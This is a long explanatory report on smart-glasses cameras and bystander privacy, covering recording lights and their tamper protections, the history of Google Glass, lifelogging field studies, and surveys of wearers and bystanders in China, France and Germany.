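Meta deliberately left the light off. It argues that people stop noticing a signal that blinks for long periods, and would then miss it when the wearer takes photos or videos to keep. It gives the example of diners in a restaurant, who may want to know that someone is photographing them but have less reason to care if the person is translating the menu. For AI features, Meta promises other protections, such as removing key identifying information.

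People might well stop noticing a light that came on for every question, so the worry about habituation is reasonable. But Meta decides when to show the light based on the wearer's purpose, and a bystander may care more about where the picture goes. On the newer glasses, the barista sees a light when the customer takes a gallery photo, which stays with the customer, but not when the customer asks a question and the picture goes to Meta.

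Google seems to follow the same rule for its glasses, which go on sale on 10 December 2026. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. On Samsung's version, it also comes on during video calls (SamMobile, 2026). In July, eWeek's *Google's Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026) noted that Google had not explained which camera uses turn on the light.

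Google relies on hiding faces when wearers ask its Gemini assistant questions. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) presents face redaction, the indicator light and encryption as the main protections. The glasses are supposed to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes a picture, and Google says it does not use these pictures for training or advertising. If this works reliably, it protects the barista better than a light, because the barista doesn't have to notice anything. Pogorelec cautions that the redaction is a design intention that buyers should test. Redaction also leaves the barista's name badge visible.

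### A second or two to react

A wearable's recording light comes on when the device starts capturing, so it can rarely prevent the capture. When a customer photographs a barista, the light flashes for one second, and by the time the barista sees it, the customer already has the photo. If the customer is filming and the barista notices the light after ten seconds, the barista can step out of view for the rest of the video, but the first ten seconds remain on the recording.

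Even if the Federal Network Agency's more favourable finding is right, a pedestrian has little time to react to the light. Two people walking towards each other at a normal pace close a five-metre gap in under two seconds. In that time, the passer-by would have to spot the light, remember what it means and turn her head.

Manufacturers could make the light come on a few seconds before the camera starts, which would give people time to object or move. The delay would also make the glasses worse at what many people buy them for, such as filming a child's first steps without reaching for a phone. It would matter less when the wearer asks the assistant about something that stays still, such as a menu.

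### Keeping wearers from hiding the light

People, including Hamburg's investigators, have defeated the safeguards meant to stop wearers from covering or disabling the light. Some people have sold this as a service. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Meta has been removing Facebook Marketplace listings offering to disable the light, and that it may ban the sellers' accounts or take legal action.

Meta's 2023 glasses would not take photos or videos if they detected something blocking the light. In July 2026 Meta announced an update that turns the camera off when the glasses detect that someone has damaged or destroyed the light. On 27 August Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables division, announced another update that stops the camera if someone covers the light during a recording. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* found that the August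 update works. Himel expects Meta to need further updates.

It's less clear which glasses have the July protection. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as an update for the second generation, while Meta says of its AI glasses in general that covering or disabling the light disables the camera. If the update is only for the second generation, people near the roughly 2 million first-generation pairs sold may not have that protection.

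Google's glasses also have sensors that detect if the recording light is covered or altered and block the camera. The company's advertising rules ban products that hide or disable recording lights, and its app store bans apps that change how the light behaves. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms. The sensors can help enforce the rule about the light, but they can't detect whether the people in a video gave permission. Google would mostly have to learn of those violations from complaints, and a stranger recorded in the street would not know whose glasses to report.

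These safeguards are worthwhile because they make secret filming harder, but they apply only where the manufacturer chose to show a light. On second-generation Meta glasses, the light stays off when the wearer asks the assistant about a stranger, so the wearer has no need to tamper with it.

### Sounds, frames, spoken commands and phone alerts

Other signals fail at different points. The table sets them against the recording light.

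| Signal | Who can perceive it | Do people notice it? | Do they understand it? | Is it early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Sighted people who are close and facing the wearer | Often not | Only if they have learned it | For long videos, but not for photos |
| Shutter sound | Hearing people within earshot | More easily, since they needn't be looking | Mostly, from phones and cameras | For long videos, but not for photos |
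| Distinctive frame | Sighted people, from further away | If the design is striking | They learn that there is a camera, but not whether it is on | Yes |
| Spoken command | Hearing people within earshot | Often, in conversation | Usually, if they know the language | Barely |
| Phone alert | Anyone with a suitable phone and app, including blind and deaf people | Until alerts become routine | They learn that glasses are nearby, but not whether they are recording | Often |

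Meta argues that a shutter sound loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical. Sound does not carry far, and clicking glasses would be unwelcome at a funeral. But Meta also counts the capture sound among the cues that alert people nearby when autocapture records a clip. Phones sold in Japan have for years had a shutter sound that owners normally can't switch off, so an audible signal can work on a mass-market device. A light and a sound together would alert more people than either alone, since a blind person or someone standing behind the wearer can hear a click.

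A recording light works better than a sound for deaf people, and they may need the warning more than others do. A camera across the room can record a conversation in sign language, while a microphone at that distance might not pick up a spoken one. But people who are signing watch each other, so they could easily miss a light blinking at another table.

A distinctive frame would give notice before any recording starts. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) describes current smart glasses as a working camera that looks like ordinary glasses. The German organisation wants binding "Safety by Design" rules so that nobody can film people without their knowledge. A conspicuous frame is harder to hide than a tiny light and does not depend on software. But it would make the glasses less attractive to buy and single out people who wear them because of a disability. Bystanders would still not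 know whether the camera was on, but this matters less as sensing becomes continuous, because a light that shines all day gives them no more information than a frame does.

A spoken command such as "take a photo" is the easiest signal to understand, because bystanders hear what is about to happen. But deaf bystanders can't hear it, and there is no command to hear when the wearer uses a button or a wristband. Hamburg's authority wants wearers to do more than rely on the light, for instance by wearing a pictogram or speaking to people before recording, according to Reuter. Speaking to people directly works better than letting them overhear a command, but hardly anyone will do it for every person in a busy street.

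Phone alerts could reach blind people through speech and deaf people through vibration. Apps that warn of nearby smart glasses already exist, and Google has explored its own system, according to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report published by KSL. Juston Payne, who manages the product at Google, said the difficulty is making the alerts useful without flooding people's phones. On a commuter train, an alert for each pair of glasses would soon become as easy to ignore as a constantly blinking light. Phone alerts would also miss anyone without a phone, including many young children.

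Izadi, who leads Google's work on smart glasses, suggested to CNN that a blind person's own glasses could detect a recording light and warn them. A blind bystander would have to wear a camera to get this warning. It would also fail in conditions where sighted people miss the light, unless the camera could detect it better than they can.

### Whether a perfect light would amount to consent

Even if an engineer solved these problems and everyone near the glasses knew a few seconds ahead that the camera was about to start, the barista would still have to choose between staying in view and leaving the counter. Payne said that an alert people can't act on can feel "weirdly disempowering", because it leaves them asking "What am I meant to do now?"

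The remaining option is to say something to the wearer. EFF says that asking a stranger not to record you can easily turn awkward or confrontational. Calli Schroeder of EPIC told CNN that a person might not feel safe asking, and that an employee might not want to confront a boss. The wearer can't treat silence as consent when someone is afraid to object.

People sometimes consent by carrying on. If a friend sees the light, knows what it means, would find it easy to say "not now" and keeps telling a story, the wearer can reasonably take that as agreement to the video. This counts as consent because the friend could easily object, which a light alone does not ensure. The friend also agrees only to what they know about, and Hamburg's authority holds that effective consent requires knowing whether the recording might go to Meta AI or be used to train a model.

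Relying on a light to settle consent also puts the duty on the wrong person. According to TNW, the campaign asks bystanders to learn a signal, while European law places the obligation on whoever does the recording. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports interviews with 31 bystanders in cafés, in which participants expressed interest in having the wearer ask permission before recording them. A light can prompt that conversation if the bystander is willing to start it, but the wearer knows beforehand what the glasses are about to do.

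## How people responded to Google Glass and early wearable cameras

Google Glass gave most people their first reason to think about cameras on other people's faces. Google announced it in April 2012 as a light frame with a camera, microphone and small transparent display above one eye. The wearer controlled it by voice or with a touchpad on the side. From 2013 Google sold it for $1,500 to selected American testers, whom it called Explorers. It opened sales to the American public in May 2014 and ended them in January 2015.

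### Documented events and legend

In March 2013, before Google had delivered Glass to any Explorers, the 5 Point Café, a bar in Seattle, announced that it was banning the device. The owner described the ban as partly a joke and partly a serious rule for customers who did not want strangers filming them. Several later bans had little to do with bystanders. Casinos worried about cheating, and the American film and cinema industries adopted a joint policy against recording devices in October 2014 because they worried about piracy. The bans are therefore a poor measure of how many people minded being filmed.

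By 2013, people were using the insult "Glasshole" for wearers who ignored those around them. In February 2014, Google used the word in a list of "Do's and Don'ts" that told Explorers to ask permission before filming people and not to be creepy or rude. *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras* (Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues, 2014) describes the list as an attempt to defuse tensions with bystanders.

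A few wearers also reported being attacked. Denning and colleagues mention Steve Mann, a pioneer of wearable computing, who reported that an employee at a Paris McDonald's assaulted him in 2012 because of the device he wore over his eye. McDonald's disputed his account, and the device was Mann's own EyeTap, not Glass. In February 2014, a Glass wearer in San Francisco reported that people in a bar had abused her and one had pulled the device off her face. These isolated reports don't show how often wearers met hostility.

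In June 2013 data protection authorities from the EU, Canada, Australia and several other countries wrote jointly to Google to ask what data Glass collected, how the company would use it and what it planned to do about face recognition. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Google replied that it had considered privacy in the design. Sounds and blinking lights would alert people nearby to a recording, and the software did not include face recognition. But in 2013 and 2014 hackers showed that they could replace the operating system and switch off the sounds and lights, so Google's assurances covered only the software it shipped.

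After Google stopped selling Glass to consumers, it sold a version to businesses from 2017 until 2023, for factory work and similar jobs where an employer decides who wears a camera.

### Whether privacy ended the product

Bystanders' discomfort with Google Glass is well documented and is often cited as the reason the product failed. But Glass had other problems too, and no controlled comparison separates the effect of each.

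The $1,500 price of Google Glass alone would have kept most people away. Glass also looked odd, and *Logging you, Logging me*, by Price, Stuart and colleagues, notes that critics objected to both its appearance and its effect on privacy. It did little that a phone could not do, and filming drained its battery quickly. Astro Teller, who ran the Google laboratory that developed Glass, said in March 2015 that the company had encouraged too much attention for what was still a prototype. That explanation is convenient for Google, but it fits a product that buyers paid to test.

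Later products help a little in separating the causes. Snapchat's parent company, Snap, sold camera sunglasses called Spectacles for about €150, a tenth of the price of Glass. They were bright, playful and obviously a camera, and they seem to have provoked far less hostility. They still sold poorly, and Snap wrote off about $40 million on them in 2017, so a low price and a friendly look were not enough without a lasting use.

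Meta's glasses have sold in the millions, with a better camera than Glass had and an assistant that can interpret its images. Their success suggests that unease about cameras isn't enough to sink a product. Glass embarrassed its wearers partly because its appearance made the camera obvious. Meta's glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans, so wearers feel less conspicuous and people nearby are less likely to notice the camera. Strong sales are therefore weak evidence that bystanders have come to accept being filmed.

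Privacy concerns most plausibly hurt Glass by making it awkward to wear in a bar or café, so an expensive device with few uses became even harder to justify.

### What bystanders said when researchers asked them

Researchers were asking people about body-worn cameras before Glass existed. Much of the early work used SenseCam, a Microsoft camera that hung from a lanyard round the neck and took pictures automatically, originally to help people with poor memory. *Encountering SenseCam* (Nguyen, Marcu and colleagues, 2009) studied how people in two North American and two European locations responded to the idea of being recorded by one. It used a method called paratyping, in which people carrying the technology hand short surveys to those they have just dealt with, who return them by post.

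Respondents would tolerate SenseCam for particular purposes. They typically wanted to know about the recording, consent to it and give permission before the data was shared, but they were unlikely to ask for deletion or take any other action. Denning and colleagues point out that the study presented the camera mainly as an aid for people with impaired memory or vision, which may have made respondents more accepting. People who mail back a survey may also differ from those who don't.

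Denning and colleagues used a visible wearer instead of a postal survey. In spring and summer 2013, during the first months of Glass, one researcher sat in Seattle cafés wearing a video headset with a dummy camera attached. A colleague then interviewed customers about it, speaking to 31 people over 12 sessions in eight cafés. Sixteen were indifferent to being around such a device, 12 reacted negatively and one positively, and some expressed more than one feeling.

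Eleven of the 31 people had not particularly noticed the headset. The true share of customers who missed it was probably higher, because the researchers had mostly approached people who seemed to have seen it and had left out those absorbed in a laptop or a conversation.

Those who did not mind often compared the glasses with phones and security cameras, which had already led them to expect recording in public. People who objected most often worried that the glasses were too subtle. A dance student said that it is obvious when someone films with a phone, and asked about the glasses, "Does it blink?" Seventeen people wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording them, seven did not or did not care, and seven gave no clear answer. Many of the 17 added conditions, such as whether they were the focus of the video, and some thought asking everyone was impractical.

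Some people also judged the wearer. A retired marine biologist said, "I look over at him, I size him up", and was content if the man didn't look like a pervert. Others worried about what could happen to the footage. A woman who worked in social services feared that a video posted online could lead violent ex-partners to their victims, and a foster parent feared that someone might identify her foster children. Bystanders can't judge that risk by sizing up the wearer, because the person who misuses a video may be someone who finds it online.

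The study covered only 31 people in one technology-heavy city, so it is better evidence of why people object than of how many do. Later work supports its main lesson that context matters. *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, by O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues, reports that the need for awareness and consent varies with what the device is doing and with the bystander's relationship to the wearer.

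For *Don't look at me that way!* (2015), Koelle, Kranz and Möller held a focus group with seven people and then asked 38 others to judge scenarios in which someone used either data glasses, which have a built-in display and camera, or a familiar device such as a phone. Participants tended to judge the glasses more critically than the familiar device in the same situation. The researchers recommended, among other things, that devices able to record show when they are recording. Because participants judged described scenes, the study measured their attitudes and doesn't show how they would act near someone wearing data glasses.

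### What happened when students wore cameras for a week

Hoyle and colleagues studied the people wearing the cameras. They gave 36 students at Indiana University a phone to wear around the neck on a bright red lanyard for a week. The phone took a photo every five minutes between 8 in the morning and 10 at night. A sticker read "photography in progress" and gave the interval. Students could pause the camera or delete the last 15, 30 or 60 minutes of photos, and each evening they reviewed the day's pictures.

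In one study, students wearing cameras paused them about twice a day on average, mainly because they were using the bathroom or were somewhere that prohibited recording. Only 5% of pauses were to avoid photographing someone nearby. Seven students used the delete function, which the researchers had built so that wearers could placate angry bystanders.

None of the students reported a conflict. Twenty-six described positive interest, and 24 said nobody had asked them to stop recording. One professor let the class vote on the camera, and two students got agreement from the members of their sorority houses. But one student's roommate disliked the camera enough to avoid the student for the rest of the study.

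Hoyle and colleagues concluded that lifelogging cameras, which record daily life automatically, were acceptable to bystanders, but they interviewed only the wearers. The camera was also less intrusive than current glasses. It recorded no speech and took 12 photos an hour, about one for every 300 that VisionClaw, the research system described earlier, sends to its AI model. For legal reasons, the researchers had told students not to wear it in many of the places where trouble was most likely, such as locker rooms and, unless the others present agreed, dormitories. In *Challenges in Running Wearable Camera-Related User Studies*, Hoyle, Kapadia and Crandall (2015) acknowledge that the legal position was unclear and that such studies only partly resemble ordinary life.

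The wearers may also have been unusually relaxed about cameras. According to *Automated wearable cameras for improving recall of diet and time use*, a study in Uganda that reviewed earlier research, 16% to 89% of people invited to join camera studies agreed, and some participants felt uncomfortable in public.

Price and colleagues ran a similar study at the University of Exeter in 2016, with 26 students in seven groups of friends or flatmates. They built a red box, 6.5 centimetres square, that also took a photo every five minutes. To invite questions, they added a sign and a light that flashed at unpredictable intervals. In both studies the students said which photos they would be comfortable showing other people, but did not have to publish any.

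| | Indiana, 2013–14 | Exeter, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Photos the wearers would share with everyone | 92% | 79% |
| Photos with a computer screen, against those without | 87% and 95% | 80% and 81% |
| Photos with people in them, against those without | No real difference | 79% and 82% |
| Requests from bystanders | 24 of 36 wearers had none to stop recording | 7 wearers had requests to delete photos |

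The Exeter results confirm that wearers were willing to share most of what an automatic camera collected. They don't confirm the Indiana students' caution about screens. That caution may reflect that most of those students studied computing. *Sensitive Lifelogs* (2015), a second analysis of the Indiana photos by Hoyle's team, suggested that wearers held back pictures of alcohol and cigarettes. The Exeter figures support this, since wearers there would share 62% of such photos and 81% of the rest.

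The evidence that wearers protected bystanders is weaker than either team's conclusions suggest. In Indiana, wearers were as likely to share a photo with people in it as one without. In Exeter, students were willing to share 73% of photos showing strangers and 82% of photos showing people they were interacting with. Price and colleagues describe this difference as protecting strangers, but also suggest that the students may have found strangers less interesting. One student reasoned that people who did not know about a picture would not be affected by it.

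### Friends objected and strangers kept quiet

The Exeter camera was the more conspicuous of the two, yet it drew fewer reactions. Every request to delete photos came from a friend or flatmate. In a pub, strangers leaned in to read the sign on one student's camera and said nothing. One student's camera had lost its sign, and people thought it was a heart monitor. The researchers had heard in earlier work that bystanders mistook a camera for a medical device and so did not ask about it.

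Friends who objected at first often changed their minds after a conversation. Two young men told one student they would avoid her, but when she offered to delete any picture they disliked, they posed for the camera. Another wearer got used to switching the camera off whenever a particular flatmate came into the room. Consent worked in these cases because the friends knew what the camera did, could easily refuse, and trusted the wearer to keep a promise.

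Even housemates could object to the camera without telling the wearer. One student learned from a flatmate that someone else in the house, who had never told her, "felt weird" about it. If the researchers had relied only on complaints made to the wearer, they would have counted this person as content. Some students noticed discomfort that nobody voiced. Three of them deleted the pictures, and two did not.

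Nguyen and colleagues found in 2009 that people wanted to be asked for permission but were unlikely to act. Both student studies fit that pattern. Their wearers carried cards that told bystanders how to contact the researchers, and nobody contacted them in either study. This is the best-supported finding of the period, and it means that wearers can learn very little about what strangers want from a lack of objections.

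### Rules for cameras in health research

Health researchers needed rules because they wanted many people to wear cameras that would show how they ate, sat and travelled. One such camera, SenseCam, took 2,000 to 3,000 pictures in 12 hours of wear. When researchers presented these studies at scientific meetings, audiences generally doubted that the pictures could be collected ethically. In *An Ethical Framework for Automated, Wearable Cameras in Health Behavior Research*, Kelly, Marshall and colleagues (2013) drew up guidelines from six SenseCam pilot studies and existing rules for research with photographs.

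The people wearing the cameras give written consent and may remove the camera at any time without explaining why. They can delete pictures in private before any researcher sees them. For everyone else, the rules depend on the relationship:

- Family members and others in the household give verbal permission before the wearer uses the camera at home.
- Friends get an explanation beforehand or, if that is impractical, when they first meet the wearer.
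- At work, the wearer asks a manager for permission, tells close colleagues and takes the camera off if they ask.
- Strangers in public places need not consent, as long as nobody publishes a picture in which they are recognisable. The wearer removes the camera wherever strangers would expect privacy, such as a changing room.

Wearers also carry a card and learn a short explanation that ends with an offer to take the camera off. Anyone they photograph can ask to have the images deleted, through the wearer or by contacting the researchers.

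Kelly and colleagues admit that photographing strangers without their knowledge resembles covert research, which raises serious ethical problems. They justify it on the ground that the research is not about those strangers. This defence is reasonable for a study that only measures how long its volunteers sit down. It would not cover an assistant that remembers whom its wearer met and what they said, because recording those people is part of the assistant's purpose.

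The rules also don't let participants keep copies of their pictures. Many asked for copies, but the researchers could not control what happened to a picture after giving it away. Consumer glasses do let wearers keep their pictures, and that archive is one of the things buyers pay for.

Researchers still use the framework. *Generation of a Free-Living Ground-Truth Validation Dataset for Wearable Measures* (Maylor, Small and colleagues, 2025) describes an Oxford team's plan to have about 160 adults wear a video camera during waking hours for three days. The wearers seek verbal permission at home and at work and carry an information card. The camera records no sound and encrypts its footage, which never leaves the university. The study excludes teachers, clinicians and carers who can't keep three days free of those duties. *Physical activity and sedentary behaviour of female adolescents in Indonesia*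 applied the same framework to schoolgirls and let people nearby ask the girls to switch the camera off.

Researchers have run camera studies under strict rules, but that doesn't show that the people in the pictures approved. The guide *Objective and subjective measurement of sedentary behavior in human adults* still lists consent from third parties among the harder problems.

### When the camera looks like ordinary glasses

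People in all these accounts reacted in roughly the same way. They saw an unfamiliar object, guessed what it was for, and then asked about it, kept away from it or complained. Google's etiquette list and the researchers' cards were both meant to help wearers handle these encounters.

People's reactions began with noticing a strange-looking device. Glass had a block of clear plastic over one eye, and the students wore red cameras with signs on them. Current smart glasses look ordinary, so a stranger has no reason to ask about them. A friend who knows that the wearer owns them can still ask, so the informal rules that worked between flatmates in Exeter may well survive. Venue bans are affected more, because bar staff in 2013 could spot Glass at the door but would now have to inspect everyone's spectacles.

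It has also become harder for bystanders to guess what a wearable camera is being used for. The student cameras had one purpose, which could be stated on a sticker. Someone who recognises Meta's glasses still can't tell whether the wearer is filming, asking the glasses about a menu or just looking at it.

A request to stop is also harder to satisfy. Hoyle and colleagues noted in 2014 that a person with prescription lenses in Glass might not be able to take it off even to visit the bathroom. Many people now have prescription lenses in their smart glasses. They can switch the glasses off instead, but a friend has to take their word for it, whereas in 2014 a friend could see a camera go into a pocket.

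One customer in Denning's café study, a 43-year-old scientist, thought the glasses were a little clandestine but expected people to be "clued in" once they became popular. The glasses are now popular, and more people presumably know they exist, but a barista still can't tell which customers are wearing them. The barista can suspect everyone in thick black frames, most of whom wear ordinary prescription glasses, or stop thinking about it, and an observer would see no objections either way.

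## What wearers do and what bystanders want today

Bystanders who say nothing to a wearer may still mind the camera, so researchers have surveyed and interviewed them. They have also questioned wearers, whose intentions matter at least as much because wearers decide when the camera runs.

### What wearers film

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) commissioned a sociologist at the University of Paris-Nanterre to study how people use smart glasses. Bruna (2026), in *The connected gaze*, interviewed seven users and 15 non-users between March and August 2026. The users liked filming from their own point of view without stopping to take out a phone. One who forgot the glasses on a beach walk found the phone a disappointing substitute. The youngest interviewees praised the glasses for making immersive clips for Instagram and TikTok, even of dull work like stocking shelves in a hypermarket.

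These uses rarely target bystanders, but a clip from a hypermarket aisle may show other shoppers, and anyone can see them if the wearer posts it. Bruna found the users mainly through social media groups devoted to the glasses, so they were probably more enthusiastic about the glasses than most owners.

People who use this kind of technology share some of the bystanders' worries. For *Speculative Privacy Concerns About AR Glasses Data Collection* (2023), Gallardo, Choy and colleagues interviewed 21 American users of augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world, and asked them to imagine a more advanced pair of glasses. Most were uncomfortable or had mixed feelings about the glasses collecting face images and voiceprints. Some worried about bystanders or their own children. They wanted notice, consent and limits on collecting data the glasses didn't need.

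Stuff's *What do people think about smart glasses* (2024) reports a survey of 1,037 Australian adults. Younger owners of smart glasses reported more filming of people without consent than older owners did. People tend to under-report behaviour that others disapprove of, so the true level may be higher. Almost 96% of owners knew another owner, so many could pick up habits from each other.

### A survey of both sides in China

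In interviews published in 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that many wearers think about bystanders but struggle to do much for them. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far wearers' willingness falls short of what bystanders expect. In mainland China, they surveyed 293 people as bystanders, recruited through university mailing lists, and 232 as wearers, recruited through enthusiast groups, brand communities and forums.

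Only 23% of the "wearers" had used camera glasses, and the rest were potential users. The group's answers therefore mostly describe how people expect to use glasses they don't own. More than 80% of participants had a degree, so they don't represent the Chinese population.

Everyone first read an explanation of the products and the recording light, then judged six scenes on seven-point scales. Bystanders rated their privacy concern, and wearers rated their concern about affecting bystanders.

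| Scene | Setting | Company | How much higher bystanders' concern was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming a travel video in the street | Public | Travel companions | 0.51 points |
| Shopping in a mall | Public | Strangers | 0.72 points |
| Documenting a meeting | Semi-public | Colleagues | No significant difference |
| Hospital consultation | Semi-public | Strangers | No significant difference |
| Party | Private | Friends | 0.79 points |
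| Filming a workout in a gym | Sensitive | Strangers | 0.42 points |

Bystanders' average concern was 5.07 and wearers' was 4.59. Answers varied by more than a point and a half within each group, so many wearers were more worried than many bystanders. The hospital was among the scenes that worried bystanders most, but wearers worried almost as much there. The gap was widest at the party, perhaps because wearers among friends assume that nobody minds.

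On average, wearers rated recording as reasonable in all six scenes, from 5.92 in the street to 4.17 in the gym. The gym average is barely above the midpoint of 4, and opinions differed widely, so many wearers must have thought recording there was unreasonable.

Wang and colleagues also had bystanders rate how much they wanted each of ten things a wearer could offer, and had wearers rate how willing they were to provide each one. Five were details about a recording: its purpose, its content, who would receive it, how long the wearer would keep it and whether AI would analyse it. The other five were protections: notice, face blurring, a promise not to upload, automatic deletion and prior consent.

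Across all six scenes, the two groups differed significantly on only two of the ten items, control over sharing and prior consent. In the gym, the gaps were wider and covered more items, at 1.04 points for sharing, 0.98 for the content of the recording, 0.81 for prior consent and 0.71 for notice.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between wearers and bystanders is persistent and structural. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that the two groups mostly agree on openness but disagree on who decides. A recording light therefore addresses the part of the problem they dispute least. The gap may also be wider than the survey shows, since respondents can promise to ask permission without having to do it.

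When the researchers asked bystanders what they would do, 65 to 90% chose some defensive action, depending on the scene. Avoiding the camera was the most common choice, at 80% in the mall and at least 52% in every scene. Between 26 and 51% would ask the wearer to stop, and 31 to 39% would ask for the recording to be deleted. At most 13% would complain to an authority. In the work meeting, 35% would accept the recording, compared with 10 to 15% in the other scenes. Wang and colleagues suggest that relations at work may discourage people from resisting.

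Only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought the recording light was good enough. Among bystanders, the most popular addition was a sound alert, chosen by 72%. Among wearers, 60% wanted to tell people themselves, but only 35% of bystanders chose that option, perhaps because it depends on the wearer remembering and bothering to do so.

Wearers who knew the glasses well were less concerned about bystanders, while bystanders' concern was high regardless of how well they knew the glasses. If experience causes the difference among wearers, the gap between wearers and bystanders will grow as more people buy glasses. But people who already worry less may also be more likely to buy them.

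### Twelve protections compared

In a second study, Wang and colleagues tested whether existing technology could close the gap. Each of the ten pairs of participants included a researcher or designer who works on how people use technology and someone who already used camera glasses. In sessions of about two hours, the pairs rated 12 protections for effectiveness, convenience, transparency and social acceptability, then chose the best for different places.

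Automatic shut-off in sensitive places scored highest for protection, at 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and 6.0 from the users. A system that asks bystanders for permission through their phones also scored well for protection, but users gave it only 2.6 for convenience. One user said that at a tourist site it might mean negotiating with 100 people and missing the moment to film. Users gave a ring of coloured light around the lens 5.7 for protection, while researchers gave it 3.9.

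Participants' choices depended on the place. For public places such as streets, 80% of participants picked the ring of light, and no user picked hand gestures for refusing. For offices and similar settings, more participants accepted spoken announcements and permission requests. For places such as changing rooms, 60 to 70% chose automatic shut-off, regardless of who was filming.

According to Wang and colleagues, every type of protection has a drawback. A signal strong enough for people to notice disrupts the occasion. One user also objected to better lights and alerts, asking, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?" Tools for refusing to be recorded give bystanders a job that should be the wearer's, and one designer compared making people wear "do not record" markers to blaming the victim. Automatic blocking takes choices away from the wearer, and tracing misused videos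 to their makers requires everyone who films to reveal their identity.

None of the 20 participants took part as an ordinary bystander, though the researchers and designers, all in their twenties, came closest. The strong support for a light in public places therefore doesn't contradict the larger survey, in which most bystanders found the light inadequate. The pairs were choosing what could work in a crowd, while the survey respondents were judging whether the light would satisfy them.

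### How the question changes the answer in France and Germany

*Les Français et les lunettes connectées* (Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, 2026), commissioned by CNIL, surveyed 2,128 French adults online in January 2026. It set quotas for sex, age, occupation, region and size of town, so its sample resembles the country much more closely than samples drawn from university mailing lists do. Nine per cent had tried smart glasses and 36% wanted to buy a pair.

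The researchers first asked people who had heard of smart glasses what came to mind, and about 2% mentioned privacy or intrusion. They later asked all respondents whether the glasses posed a privacy problem, giving filming without consent and surveillance as examples, and 67% agreed. The gap may partly reflect the prompting in the second question. People can object strongly to secret filming when a survey raises it and still never think to look for a recording light on a stranger's glasses.

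Potéreau and Gouttefangeas also asked how people would feel near someone wearing smart glasses in public, allowing up to three answers. Distrust was the most common answer, at 41%, followed by curiosity at 30% and unease at 24%, while 14% said they would be indifferent. Overall, 58% of respondents gave at least one negative reaction, as did 64% of women, but 64% of men under 35 gave at least one positive reaction. These answers apply only when people recognise the glasses, so they can't show how often anyone would feel this way.

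*How do the French view smart glasses?* (Biéri, 2026) found that 81% of respondents thought smart glasses carried a higher risk of filming without consent than phones. Nearly nine in ten would find it disturbing if someone filmed them with glasses without telling them.

French respondents were much less keen on sound than the Chinese bystanders. Only 18% preferred an audible signal, while 29% preferred a light, 26% a combination of signals and 23% a phone notification. Differences in how the surveys asked the question probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues asked what should supplement the existing light and accepted several answers. The French figures add up to nearly 100%, which suggests that people could pick only one. The Chinese participants had also just read about the light, while the French introduction mentioned cameras and microphones but no light.

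In Germany, the industry association Bitkom commissioned a survey of people aged 16 and over, which it describes as representative. Its *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* reports that 43% had used smart glasses or would like to, 76% did not want others to record them with such glasses, and 82% considered it important for glasses to clearly show when they are recording. The 43% is not comparable with the 36% in France, because people may want to try smart glasses without wanting to buy them.

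If the first two German figures cover the same respondents, at least 19% of them would use the glasses but don't want to appear in other people's recordings. That overlap would mean wearers and bystanders aren't two separate groups with opposed interests. Bitkom, which prefers better design and public education to banning products, can cite the 82% in support of a clearer light. But that question was about visible marking, so the result doesn't show that a light would be enough for people who don't want others to record them at all.

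### Glasses as a source of evidence

Some people want glasses precisely because others may not agree to be recorded. Bruna found that people used them, or imagined using them, to watch others and collect proof for everyday disputes. He thinks this tends to turn ordinary life into a series of potential legal cases. Even some non-users who disliked the glasses regretted not having a pair at a particular moment.

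Bruna's 22 interviews show that this motive exists and how people justify it, but not what share of wearers have it. He recruited the non-users through chains of acquaintances and deliberately included rural people and people with less formal education, whom the Chinese survey largely missed. He also found that people's ability to use the devices varied widely, which gives some people power over others.

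The EDPB published Bruna's report on 13 October 2026, with a note that the views are the author's own. On the same day it adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), which warns that people who might be on camera may act less spontaneously and conform. That prediction is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing how people behave with and without the glasses nearby, which interviews and opinion polls can't do.

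Recording without agreement is easier to defend when the person on camera holds power over the wearer. Someone facing a violent partner or an abusive police officer can't be expected to ask permission first, and a bright recording light or loud shutter sound could put the wearer in danger. But a camera without those signals would also make it easier for a violent partner to secretly monitor their victim.

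American police forces have warned each other that people are using Meta's glasses to film inside prisons and police premises, according to Developpez.com's *Les forces de police aux USA craignent que les lunettes connectées*. Officers on duty have only a weak claim to avoid scrutiny of how they treat people, but detainees in the background have a stronger claim to privacy because they can't leave and a video could reveal that they are in custody.

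### Men who secretly film women

Covert filming of women has caused the most public alarm. University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) describes its researchers' analysis of 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026 linked to "pick-up artists", men who trade techniques for approaching women. Men wearing smart glasses approached women to get their phone number or Instagram name and then posted the encounter. They filmed some of the women at work, in the gym or in swimwear on the beach.

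In a subset of covert, first-person videos, the researchers classified about 60% of the interactions as potential harassment. Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to end the conversation. In about 43% of the videos, the women also faced abusive comments online, and some commenters revealed personal details. If that share applies to all 350 videos, it would be about 150 videos. The university describes these findings as early and doesn't give the size of the covert subset.

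Reports from other countries describe similar behaviour:

- In France the child protection association e-Enfance has warned of a growing number of women whom men with smart glasses film without their knowledge, according to Chauvin (2026), in *Quand les lunettes connectées deviennent un instrument voyeurisme pour les réseaux sociaux*.
- In Ghana and Kenya, people accused a Russian vlogger of secretly filming women he approached, as TechCabal's *When smart glasses harm, who is accountable?* (2026) recounts.
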